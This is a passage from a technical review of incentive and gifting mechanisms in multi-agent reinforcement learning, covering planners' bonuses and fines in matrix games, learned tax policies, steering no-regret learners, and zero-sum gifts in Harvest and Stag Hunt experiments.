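In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, suppose the planner controls only a bonus b for cooperating. Each agent has a single parameter θ and cooperates with probability p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 3/16 when p is 1/4. Cooperating adds 2 to social welfare whatever the partner does, so ∇ᵢV is 2 × 3/16 = 3/8. The expected bonus is pb, so raising b by 1 adds 3/16 to the agent's gradient. The product of 3/8 and 3/16 is positive, about 0.07, so the planner raises the bonus.

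Without the bonus b, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so the agent's own gradient is (b − 1) × 3/16. Cooperation therefore falls until the bonus passes 1, then rises. As the agents settle on defection, p(1 − p) shrinks, which weakens the planner's signal because it contains that factor twice. If the planner raises the bonus slowly, the agents may almost stop responding to it.

The look-ahead comes from LOLA, a method that lets a self-interested agent steer an opponent's learning to its own advantage. Baumann and colleagues use it to benefit the group.

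### Hidden parameters and the cost of paying

The update rule needs the agents' policy parameters and gradients, which a designer may not have. If the planner can't calculate the gradients exactly, it can estimate them from sampled play. If it can't see the policies either, Baumann and colleagues propose fitting a copy of each one by choosing the parameters that make the agent's observed actions most likely:

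θ̂ᵢ = argmax Σ log π(aᵢᵗ | sᵗ)

where the sum runs over the steps t. For an agent with one parameter, this simply means counting. If the agent cooperated in 30 of 100 rounds, the planner assumes a cooperation probability of 0.3. The planner then uses θ̂ᵢ in place of θᵢ. Baumann and colleagues did not test this version. It would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because an agent's actions reveal its current policy more directly than its step size or learning rule.

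They also penalized the planner for making payments. The penalty is α times the length of the vector of expected payments, which is √((V₁ᵖ)² + (V₂ᵖ)²) for two agents. A fine is therefore penalized as much as a reward of the same size, although a reward and a fine for the same agent can cancel out in the expected value. In the experiments, α was only 0.0002.

### Three games with and without the planner

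Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on pairs of one-parameter agents, each starting with a 0.25 probability of cooperating. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the milder Stag Hunt with a threshold of one half, and a version of Chicken in which exploiting a cooperator earns 3.5 and being exploited earns 2. The planner could pay or fine each agent up to 3 per round. After 4,000 episodes, they switched the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

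| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fear | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Without planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Social welfare improved less evenly across the games than cooperation did. Welfare rose from 2.02 to 5.98 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 2.00 to 5.96 in the Stag Hunt, but only from 5.44 to almost 6 in Chicken. In Chicken, one cooperator and one defector already earn 5.5 in total, so the agents had little to gain from the planner.

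The switch-off results fit the earlier distinction between selecting an equilibrium and creating one. After the switch-off, cooperation kept rising in the Stag Hunt, which already has a cooperative equilibrium, and almost disappeared in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has none.

In Chicken, results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in this game, but the gain from defecting against a cooperator is 0.5, half of that in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So the agents were probably still drifting away from mutual cooperation when the experiment ended, and might not have settled at 53.8%.

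Baumann and colleagues also tried a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten agents, who learned to cooperate with high probability when the planner was present and to defect when it was not. The researchers conclude that the method scales easily, but this game is barely harder than the two-agent version. An agent still earns exactly 1 more by defecting, no matter how many others cooperate, so the same bonus of slightly more than 1 per agent is enough.

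The planner's task in these experiments was also easier than it would be with fully independent learners. The planner used exact expected returns, and the agents learned with a centralised critic, a value estimator with access to information about all the agents.

### From rewarding cooperation to punishing defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Greed and fear both soon fell below zero. Later, the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and punished defection instead.

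The cost term explains the change. A bonus of 1.5 for cooperating and a fine of 1.5 for defecting have the same effect on an agent's choice, but the planner applies them at different times. The table shows their expected size per agent in each round.

| Probability of cooperating | Bonus for cooperating | Fine for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 1.485 | 0.015 |

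Rewards require less total payment than fines while cooperation is rare, but more once it is common. As defection died out, the planner imposed fewer fines, and the payments it actually made approached zero.

The threatened fine, however, did not shrink in the same way. An agent that cooperates 99% of the time pays an average of 0.015 per round in this example, but it cooperates because it would be fined 1.5 each time it defected. Switching off the planner removes that threat. A designer who looked only at the payments near the end of training might think the planner was no longer needed, which would be true in the Stag Hunt but false in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

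A planner that can only give rewards can't reduce its incentives this way. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues limited incentives to between 0 and 2. Even after their own, more successful planner had learned the game, the agent pulling the lever still received slightly more than 1 in most episodes, because otherwise it had no reason to pull it.

### Redistribution and estimated gradients

In one variant, Baumann and colleagues made the planner budget-balanced, so it could only move reward from one agent to the other. In another, the planner estimated its gradients from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly.

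| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation, exact gradients | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, budget-balanced | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Mutual cooperation, estimated gradients | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Average payments per round, exact gradients | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Average payments per round, budget-balanced | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Average payments per round, estimated gradients | 3.31 | 2.65 | 4.89 |

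The budget-balanced planner did worst in the Stag Hunt, where the standard deviation was 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs at about 99% and three near zero would give the reported average and this spread, so the planner probably either succeeded or failed almost completely in each run.

Baumann and colleagues suggest that the Stag Hunt calls for making mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution can't do. But redistribution could have solved the game by making a defector give slightly more than 1 to a cooperating partner, since cooperating would then earn more whatever the partner did. Timing may better explain the failure. In this Stag Hunt, an agent's cooperation adds 4q to social welfare, where q is the probability that its partner cooperates. This gain is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the partner learns to defect, whereas in the Prisoner's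 Dilemma it stays at 2. A budget-balanced planner has fewer payments to adjust, so its incentives may grow too slowly to reverse the shift toward defection before the gain it learns from disappears.

Estimated gradients hurt results most in the two games without a cooperative equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation dropped to 61.3%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the planner paid over four times as much as it did with exact gradients. In the Stag Hunt, the agents still cooperated, presumably because imprecise incentives only had to get them past the threshold, but the planner paid about eleven times as much. The planner could see the agents' policies in these tests, and having to infer them would add another source of error.

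### Planning in larger environments

In his thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) tried the same method in the two-agent version of Coin. The agents used neural networks, and the planner had access to the value functions they learned with. Two agents that pick up every coin earn 0 on average, and all five runs ended at least somewhat above that.

The results varied widely, though, and no run reached full cooperation. In one run, an agent scored far below 0 while its partner benefited. Baumann suggests that the planner may have rewarded or punished the agents for picking up any coin, regardless of colour. Learning also took more than 100,000 episodes, compared with 4,000 in the matrix games.

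Yang and colleagues' method, MetaGrad, follows the same basic idea but measures the effect of an update instead of approximating it. The agents play, and each updates its policy using its own reward and the planner's incentives. They then play again with their new policies, and the planner judges the incentives by the social welfare in this second round. The planner works out how each incentive contributed by differentiating through the agents' update. The second round also provides the data for the agents' next update, so the method doesn't need extra episodes.

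Yang and colleagues trained agents with separate policies in Escape Room, using eight runs per method. With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best possible result is about 26. The three that leave receive 30 in total, the other two lose 2 in total by pulling the lever, and the planner gives those two slightly more than 2 in incentives. MetaGrad reached this optimum, and also the optimum of about 40 with ten agents, five of whom must pull the lever. Baumann and colleagues' planner learned more slowly in a two-agent version and became unstable, so Yang and colleagues stopped those runs after 6,000 episodes.

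MetaGrad also worked in a small version of Cleanup with two agents. The planner received as input the whole map and which agents had used their cleaning beams, and it set separate incentives for cleaning, collecting apples and everything else. One agent learned to clean in return for incentives while the other collected apples. With an ordinary reinforcement learner as the planner, both agents tried to collect apples and social welfare stayed low.

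The Cleanup agents shared policy parameters, however, so Escape Room is better evidence about independent learners. In both games, the planner also had access to the agents' parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues say the planner could instead learn models of the agents from their behaviour, as some earlier methods do, but they did not test this.

### Learning to set taxes

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used deep reinforcement learning to train both the agents in simulated economies and a planner that set their taxes. In simple one-step economies, the planner found the tax policy that is optimal in economic theory. In more complex ones, its taxes improved social welfare and the trade-off between equality and productivity compared with the alternatives tested, even though the agents learned to game the tax system.

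Yang and colleagues classify this planner as an ordinary reinforcement learner, the kind that failed in Escape Room. They argue that taxation is easier for it because agents earn something under almost any tax, which gives the planner feedback on how they are behaving. In Escape Room, nobody earns anything until the incentive for pulling the lever exceeds 1, so a planner that offers slightly too little learns nothing from the result.

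Learning was still unstable, so Zheng and colleagues used a curriculum to steady it. In Yang and colleagues' version, the agents first learned in an economy without taxes. The planner then introduced taxes gradually, with a cap on the top rate that rose from 10% to 100% over 8,000 episodes.

Yang and colleagues rebuilt the planner from the published information and compared it with MetaGrad and US federal tax rates. In their simulation, agents gather resources, trade them and build houses for income. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares, so the taxes are budget-balanced. The score is total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

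MetaGrad scored highest without a curriculum. It led to more production than the federal rates but less equality, though lower-skilled agents still had higher incomes because they traded more. With a curriculum, it again beat the federal rates in three of four runs, but its score fell suddenly in the other. Unlike the original, the rebuilt AI Economist did not beat the federal rates, even with the curriculum. The researchers used a smaller map and their own implementation, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the method depends heavily on its settings.

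Looking only one update ahead can also favour the wrong policy for a long time, because redistribution affects equality immediately but takes many updates to affect effort. In one MetaGrad run, the planner taxed skilled agents heavily early in training, which made incomes almost equal and raised the score straight away. The agents then learned that extra work brought them little, and production collapsed several thousand episodes later. Production recovered after the planner eventually changed its taxes.

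The economy isn't known to be a social dilemma either. These experiments show that a planner can learn useful taxes, but they provide less evidence about whether it can get agents to cooperate when each would rather defect.

### When average payments can shrink to zero

The methods of Baumann and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues need a good model of how the agents learn. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study what a designer can achieve with much weaker assumptions about learning. Their designer knows the game, observes play and can pay the agents but not charge them.

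The only assumption about how the agents learn is that they have no regret in the long run. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight, including any payments on offer. A no-regret learner can make mistakes, but its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows. The designer knows an upper limit R(T) on each agent's total regret.

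In a one-step game, the designer chooses a target equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The designer gives a small bonus α to every agent that plays its target action, and also compensates those agents if another agent deviates from the target.

In the Stag Hunt with a penalty for hunting alone, the designer could offer each agent α for hunting, plus another 7 if its partner forages. Hunting then earns 2 + α if the partner hunts and −6 + 7 + α = 1 + α if it forages, while foraging always earns 1, so hunting is better in both cases. Once both agents hunt, the designer pays each of them only α, though it would still owe the extra 7 to a hunter whose partner foraged.

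The bonus should not be too small. If the partner forages, an agent that also forages gives up only α, so with a tiny bonus it can keep foraging for a long time without much regret, and the designer pays 7 for each lone hunt in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and set α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T and n is the number of agents. They prove that the average payment to each agent is then at most 2√ε, as is the distance between average play and the target.

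For common no-regret algorithms, R(T) grows like √T, so the limit on the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/4). With 10,000 times as many rounds, that limit is 10 times smaller, but the limit on total payments is 1,000 times larger. An average payment that approaches zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the total stays bounded.

### What a fixed budget rules out

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget is enough to guarantee success. In their example, a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, and the two learners play the bad one whenever the designer's offers leave it stable. When an offer makes it unstable, the learners respond with behaviour that costs the designer more than half a unit, so a budget of B can pay for fewer than 2B such rounds. Once the money has gone, the learners can play the bad equilibrium forever with little regret, because neither can do better by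 changing only its own action.

A designer who knows how the agents learn can sometimes succeed with a limited budget, even though no such budget works for all learners. In Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the planner gave incentives for 4,000 episodes, and cooperation continued after the incentives ended. The agents learned by gradient ascent, which kept them in the cooperative basin of attraction once they were there. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns guarantees against every possible no-regret learner, including ones that abandon a good equilibrium for no gain.

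For the average payment to shrink to zero, the target must also be an equilibrium of the original game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gains 1 by defecting, so a designer that can only make positive payments must give each cooperating agent at least 1 in every round. Baumann and colleagues' planner avoided this cost because it could fine agents for defecting, which costs nothing while everyone cooperates.

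A designer may be able to do more in repeated dilemmas, since some already have cooperative equilibria to steer the agents towards. *Deep mechanism design* gives the example of agents that share a renewable resource for an unknown length of time. Zhang and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case directly, because they apply to games with a finite number of moves, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round still has no equilibrium in which the agents cooperate.

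### Games with several moves

In games with several moves, average payments can shrink at the same T^(−1/4) rate, with a fixed cap on the payment in any round, if the designer sees each agent's complete strategy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. If the designer sees only the moves the agents actually make, no single cap works for every game.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a version of the Stag Hunt for n agents. A chance move usually leads to one agent choosing alone, and only occasionally to a group hunt. If the designer rewards an agent for choosing the stag when alone, it must keep paying after everyone has learned to cooperate. The only other useful time to pay is when an agent starts a group hunt and the next one doesn't join. This happens so rarely that the payment has to grow in proportion to n, so any fixed cap is too low for a large enough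 group. If the cap can rise with T, the average payment still goes to zero, but more slowly, at a rate of T^(−1/8).

Payments alone can't always steer learners to equilibria that require agents to randomise, but a designer that can also recommend actions to each agent can. If the game has one step or the designer sees complete strategies, the designer can also work out the best equilibrium while steering the agents towards it. The limit on average payments then shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/6). Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a designer can do this in longer games when it sees only the agents' moves.

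They tested their method for observed moves in small benchmark games, including a simplified form of poker. In most of them, a payment cap of 8 or less was enough for the learners to reach the exact target in a finite number of rounds. They had calculated the best equilibrium in advance, and the learners used CFR+, an algorithm that works through the full game tree. Calculating the equilibrium and running CFR+ are both impractical in an environment like Cleanup, where neural-network learners also lack the regret guarantees that the theorems depend on.

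## What changes when agents can give reward to one another?

With gifting, the agents themselves decide who should receive extra reward, rather than a planning agent outside the game. Each agent learns when to give the same way it learns everything else. The designer still has to build the giving action into the environment, but doesn't choose when an agent gives or what behaviour earns a gift.

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) defines a gift as a reward that one agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action. To test whether ordinary learning algorithms would find a use for gifting, Lupu and Precup gave their agents no model of one another and no separate way to communicate.

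### Who pays for a gift

Lupu and Precup compare three rules.

| Rule | Cost to the giver | Source of the reward | Limit on giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The full value of the gift | The giver | None |
| Fixed budget | Nothing | The environment | A set amount per episode |
| Replenishable budget | Nothing | The environment | A budget that grows with the agent's extrinsic reward |

Zero-sum gifts are budget-balanced, but gifts from a budget add reward to the system, and an agent can't take what it doesn't give away as its own reward. Lupu and Precup compare the fixed budget to a government subsidy for companies that adopt green technology. They also warn that if the budget is large, agents may learn to pursue gifts instead of reward from the environment. Under the replenishable rule, only reward from the environment refills the budget, so two agents can't keep their budgets full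 by passing gifts back and forth.

### Gifting in Harvest

Lupu and Precup tested the rules in Harvest with ten agents, each controlled by a deep Q-network. An agent could fire a gifting beam, which split a reward of 1 equally among the other agents in range. It could also fire a tagging beam, which removed another agent from play for 25 steps without directly changing either agent's reward. The fixed budget was 40 per episode, and the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples.

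Without gifting, the agents learned to pick apples faster than they could grow back, and returns collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Returns recovered once the agents tagged one another often enough to keep the number of pickers down. Both budget rules led to a collapse of the same size and length. With zero-sum gifts, returns dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the other groups. By the end of training, all the groups had about the same number of active agents and the same level of equality, so zero-sum gifting mainly made training smoother.

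Zero-sum gifting seems to have helped mainly by teaching agents to aim their tagging beam early, rather than by making them generous. The agents chose many of their early actions at random, so they sometimes gave by accident, and the giver lost 1 reward if anyone was in range. An agent could avoid this loss by tagging whoever stood in front of it. The gifting and tagging beams had the same range, and Lupu and Precup argue that the agents therefore learned to aim before they needed tagging to protect the apples. For most of the period in which the other groups collapsed, the zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifting but kept more rivals out of play, so they must have hit with a larger share of their shots.

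Lupu and Precup also suggest that the agents used gifts to encourage restraint. When the researchers ran policies saved during training with both beams disabled, those from the zero-sum group harvested more sustainably between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, though they too became greedy later. However, the zero-sum agents had trained with more of their rivals tagged out, which could also have changed how they learned to harvest. The gift explanation also requires agents to give more to neighbours that leave apples alone, which the experiment doesn't show.

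Under all three rules, the agents eventually stopped giving almost entirely. An agent earns more by accepting gifts and spending its time on apples. A gift might benefit the giver later by changing what the recipient learns, but these learners had no way to connect a gift with that delayed effect.

A later test found a smaller effect in Harvest. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained independent actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, with either zero-sum gifts or gifts from a replenishable budget. Over 20 runs, gifting made little difference with six agents. Twelve agents did slightly better with gifting than without incentives, but their performance still declined later in training as they became more aggressive. These agents didn't have to take a fixed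 share of random actions, so they could stop giving as soon as they learned that it lowered their own reward, and they had less reason to tag others as protection against accidental gifts. The environments also differed in size and episode length, so this is only one possible reason for the weaker result.

### Why giving never pays in a one-shot game

Wang and colleagues propose zero-sum gifting as an alternative to making every agent learn from the group's summed reward. In a one-shot game with N agents, agent i chooses its ordinary action sᵢ and a gift gᵢ ≥ 0 at the same time. Its payoff is

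uᵢ(s) − gᵢ + [1/(N − 1)] × Σ gⱼ

where uᵢ(s) is its payoff in the original game and the sum runs over the other agents j.

If the agent keeps the same ordinary action but gives nothing, its payoff rises by exactly gᵢ, because the other agents have already chosen their actions and gifts and only the −gᵢ term changes. Not giving therefore strictly dominates giving, and no agent gives in any equilibrium.

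Without gifts, the payoffs are those of the original game, so an equilibrium of the new game must also be an equilibrium of the original. The reverse is also true, because at an equilibrium of the original game no agent can gain by changing its ordinary action, and adding a gift only lowers its payoff. The two games therefore have the same equilibria. Wang and colleagues prove this for equilibria in deterministic policies, and it extends to randomised policies because an equilibrium policy never assigns probability to a strictly dominated action.

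Zero-sum gifts therefore can't resolve a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1 and a cooperating partner also gives 1.5, the agent gets 4.5 by cooperating and 5.5 by defecting, so it still gains 1 by defecting. The earlier bonus of 1.5 made cooperation dominant in this game because only cooperators received it. Giving from a free budget doesn't help either if a defector gets the same gift as a cooperator.

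A gift made at the end of the game can depend on what the recipient did, but a self-interested agent has nothing to gain by paying once the recipient has acted. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) added such a gifting step after a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for groups of two, four and eight agents. In five runs per setting, agents ended up at a poor equilibrium both with and without gifting. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) gives an example in which payments make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but its players sign binding promises before they act.

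### Gifting in the Stag Hunt

In a one-shot game, zero-sum gifts can only affect which of the existing equilibria the agents learn. Wang and colleagues study this in a Stag Hunt where each agent has four actions: hunt, forage, hunt and give, or forage and give. The gift size is fixed, usually at 10.

Wang and colleagues first calculated how gifting changes the basins of attraction. Each agent had a softmax policy with one parameter per action, where a higher parameter makes that action more likely. Both agents followed the exact gradient of their own expected reward from each starting policy in a grid. The calculation was repeated for gifts from 1 to 20 and for three levels of risk, with payoffs for hunting alone of −2, −6 and −10. Gifting enlarged the basin of mutual hunting at every level of risk, and larger gifts generally enlarged it more. In a separate training run that began with frequent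 gifts, the agents gave less and less and ended up hunting without gifts, as the theorem requires.

They also added gifting to the deep Q-network experiment described earlier, in which agents must learn the payoffs from experience. The table compares the shares of 1,024 runs that ended at the prosocial equilibrium. In the games with three and four agents, each agent plays the medium-risk Stag Hunt with every other agent.

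| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (−10 for hunting alone) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk (−6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk (−2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three agents | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two agents, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Among the one-shot games, gifting helped most where hunting was most dangerous, and it helped slightly more still in the ten-round game. Even with gifting, at least 78% of runs in every row failed to reach the prosocial equilibrium. In the low-risk game, gifting seems to have done slight harm, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of actions agents must explore. But chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

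### Do gifts make hunting safer?

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of gifts to a lower risk for the recipient. With a gift of 10, an agent that hunts alone gets 4 instead of −6. But its partner chooses the gift without seeing the recipient's action, so an agent that forages also receives the 10 and gets 11, which is still 7 more than it would get by hunting alone.

Gifts received also cancel out of the exact learning equations. Wang and colleagues don't separate the effect of receiving gifts from that of giving them, so the calculation that follows is a new derivation from their model. With a softmax policy, exact gradient ascent changes the parameter of each action at a rate of

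probability of the action × (expected reward of the action − agent's average reward)

If an agent's partner gives it 10 half the time, whatever the agent does, the expected reward of every action rises by 5, and so does the agent's average reward. The difference between each action's expected reward and the average doesn't change, so for any given pair of policies, the agent's next update is the same as it would have been without the gifts.

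The agent's own gifts do not cancel, because only two of its four actions carry the cost. Let h and f be the probabilities that it hunts or forages without giving, P its total probability of hunting, G its total probability of giving and c the size of a gift. Let D be the expected reward from hunting minus that from foraging, which in the medium-risk game is 8p − 7 if the partner hunts with probability p. The parameter for hunting without a gift, minus the parameter for foraging without one, changes at a rate of

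D × [h(1 − P) + fP] + cG(h − f)

The part with D is the ordinary incentive, which favours foraging whenever p is below 7/8. The part with c comes from the cost of giving, which lowers the agent's own average reward by cG. The two actions without a gift, hunting and foraging, therefore compare better with the average. Their parameters rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the cost speeds up learning towards whichever of the two is already more likely.

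Suppose both agents hunt 80% of the time and give half the time, whichever action they take. Then D is −0.6, h is 0.4 and f is 0.1. The ordinary incentive contributes about −0.1, and the reward lost by giving contributes 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the agents move towards hunting. As the calculation continues, their probability of hunting passes 7/8 while they still give in roughly one round in seven, and hunting is then the better action even without gifts. Without the ability to give, the same pair would have learned to forage.

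The effect is too weak to help every pair that leans towards hunting. If both agents hunt 60% of the time and give half the time, the ordinary incentive contributes −0.53 and the cost of giving contributes 0.5, so they end up foraging. If both choose among the four actions with equal probability, h equals f, and the cost has no initial effect on the choice between hunting and foraging.

The effect can also reverse briefly if an agent gives more than half the time. The more likely of its two giving actions loses probability fastest, so the agent may hunt less overall at first, even though hunting without a gift is becoming more likely relative to foraging.

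In the Stag Hunt, this effect helps more pairs than it hurts, because it changes direction at about one half while the threshold for hunting is 7/8. Similar pairs that hunt less than half the time would have learned to forage anyway. Between one half and 7/8, the reward an agent loses by giving can change the outcome in favour of hunting. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' basin calculations, since all three of their games have thresholds above one half and a larger gift means a larger c.

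In a game with a threshold below one half, however, the same effect could turn agents away from cooperation. Wang and colleagues include one such game, Assurance, which pays each agent 2 if both take the first action, 1 if both take the second and 0 otherwise. Its threshold is 1/3, so gifts that reduce the giver's own reward should hurt exact-gradient learners whose probability of cooperating starts between 1/3 and 1/2. Yet among the deep Q-networks, gifting raised the share of runs that reached the better equilibrium from 56.8% to 63.3%, so the derivation doesn't fully explain those results.

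### Keeping agents that already lean towards hunting

The percentages for the deep Q-networks suggest that gifting mostly preserved cooperation that existed by chance at the start. Each network received a constant input, so its initial preference came only from its random starting weights. If hunting and foraging are equally likely to rank first, all the agents start out favouring hunting in 25% of two-agent runs, 12.5% of three-agent runs and about 6% of four-agent runs. The corresponding medium-risk results with gifting were 21.4%, 12.1% and 7.4%.

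Random exploration could explain why such starts often failed without gifting. At first, each agent chose a random action 30% of the time, so an agent that favoured hunting hunted 85% of the time. That rate is above the 75% threshold in the low-risk game, where 25.4% of runs succeeded without gifting, close to the expected 25%. The rate is just below the medium-risk threshold of 87.5% and further below the high-risk threshold of about 92%, and success rates in those games were 8.6% and 0.0%. Exploration fell to 1% over 20,000 steps, so agents that kept hunting for long enough would have found it worthwhile.

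Receiving gifts may have helped by giving agents that time. An agent's Q-network learns the value of an action mainly when the agent takes that action. A partner that gives only when exploring gives 15% of the time, which adds an average of 1.5 per round to the recipient's reward. An agent that favours hunting adds this quickly to its estimate for hunting but more slowly to its estimate for foraging, so foraging might look worse than it is until exploration has fallen.

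Wang and colleagues' results don't directly test this hypothesis. One test would be to record which action each network favoured at the start and compare the final outcomes. Another would be to deduct each gift from the giver's reward without passing it to anyone. If hunting became just as common, the recipient's supposed reduction in risk could not be the cause.

### What repetition adds

In repeated play, an agent can base its gifts of reward on its partner's past behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an agent gives its partner 1.5 in the round after the partner cooperates and nothing after it defects. Cooperating reduces the partner's reward by 1 now and adds 1.5 in the next round, so it is worthwhile if the partner values reward in the next round at least two-thirds as much as reward now. The giver gains 3 from the partner's cooperation and gives up 1.5 in return.

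The giver would still be 1.5 better off if it kept the reward after its partner cooperated, so it has a reason to give only if it would otherwise lose enough future cooperation. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) proves that, in long-running games where everyone can see the transfers, equilibria can support any feasible division of the payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone. For example, two sufficiently patient agents in this Prisoner's Dilemma could divide the 6 from mutual cooperation into 4.5 and 1.5, because each would still get more than the 1 from mutual defection.

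Wang and colleagues point out that repetition can introduce new equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift. But their ten-round Stag Hunt is too short to support a gift of 10. In the last round in which an agent would give, it saves 10 by not giving. Its partner can respond by refusing to hunt again, but the agent can still forage for 1 per round instead of earning 2 by hunting together. At most nine rounds remain, so it loses at most 9, which is less than it saved. No equilibrium can include the gift, although an eleventh round would be just enough to support one in the first round. The increase from 0.0% to 19.7% in the ten-round experiment therefore probably came from the way the agents learned, as in the one-shot game.

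Experiments with longer repeated games have not shown independent learners discovering stable exchanges of gifts. Phan and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 150 rounds per episode, where each agent could see what both had done in the previous round. With either gifting rule, the agents converged to mutual defection, as they did without gifts, and earned less than they would have by playing randomly.

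Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, got similar results with Q-learners that used simulated quantum circuits instead of neural networks. In 15 runs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and defected, while agents with a fixed gift budget cooperated only in brief phases. In a repeated low-risk Stag Hunt, agents using most of the other methods learned to hunt after seeing their partner cooperate, but agents with zero-sum gifts did not. The gifts were worth only 1. Agents could see each other's previous game actions but not the gifts, so they could reward past cooperation but couldn't respond directly to a gift by giving one back.

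Agents can learn to give if someone reliably reciprocates, but a group of learners may not develop reciprocity on its own. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) tested this in a game where players start with five chips and, on each turn, either give one of their own to another player or discard it. The chips are not rewards, but the winners share a payoff of 1. When every player was learning, giving fell to zero. When one player was instead a program that returned gifts, the learner adapted and gave chips to it.

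One obstacle is knowing whom to reward. Lupu and Precup cite two conditions from evolutionary biology for reciprocal altruism. Animals must have many chances to help one another, and they must be able to identify cheats that accept help without returning it. The agents in their Harvest experiments had plenty of chances to give, but they all looked alike, so they could not identify cheats. Giving each agent a visible identity would solve this in a small group, but each agent would then have to learn how to treat every other agent separately, which becomes harder as the group grows.

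### Building the condition into the gift

A designer can also make gifts depend on behaviour by writing the rule into the learning algorithm. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with zero-sum gifts. Each agent estimates how much better another agent's action was for it than that agent's predicted average action would have been. It gives the other agent a share of its reward in proportion to the difference, or nothing if the action was no better. The agent can't decide to keep this share, so the theorem about dominated gifts doesn't apply.

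If both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probability q and predict this correctly, this rule makes each agent give a share 1 − q of its reward to a partner that cooperates and nothing to one that defects. When each round is treated separately, cooperating earns 3 − 4q more than defecting on average after these gifts. Cooperation is therefore better when q is below 3/4, but defection is better above that, because a partner that almost always cooperates receives almost nothing for doing so.

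This simplified calculation agrees with Kong and colleagues' analysis. In their model, agents learn to cooperate fully in Stag Hunts, but in Prisoner's Dilemmas their probability of cooperating settles above one half but below one.

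## Can an agent learn which payments will change another agent's behaviour?

In Kong and colleagues' method, a formula sets the size of the gifts. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in which each agent instead learns what to pay the others for each action by estimating how its payments change what they learn. MetaGrad, the planner described earlier, later applied the same idea to a central designer.

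### The delayed effect of a payment

Yang and colleagues designed Escape Room, the lever-and-door game described earlier, to show why payments are hard to learn. In the two-agent version, one agent must pull the lever, losing 1, so that the other can leave through the door and gain 10. An agent also loses 1 if it goes to the door when nobody pulls the lever, but loses nothing by staying put. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after five steps.

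The best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9. But if the agents move only once, pulling the lever earns −1 and staying put earns 0, whatever the other agent does. Neither agent has a reason to pull, so the door stays shut.

A payment can solve this. If the agent at the door pays p to the agent at the lever, they end up with 10 − p and p − 1. Any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both better off than staying put. A payment of 2 gives them 8 and 1, and a payment of 5.5 splits the gain equally.

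An agent that treats paying as an ordinary action has trouble learning which payments will change another agent's behaviour, because paying lowers its return now and the benefit usually comes many episodes later. Gifts died out in Harvest for the same reason. Seeing the partner's move before deciding whether to pay doesn't help, because by then the partner has already gone to the lever.

### Learning through the recipient's update

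A LIO agent has a policy that chooses its ordinary actions and a separate incentive function that chooses its payments to other agents. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions as input, and outputs a payment between zero and a fixed cap for each of those agents.

Training repeats four steps:

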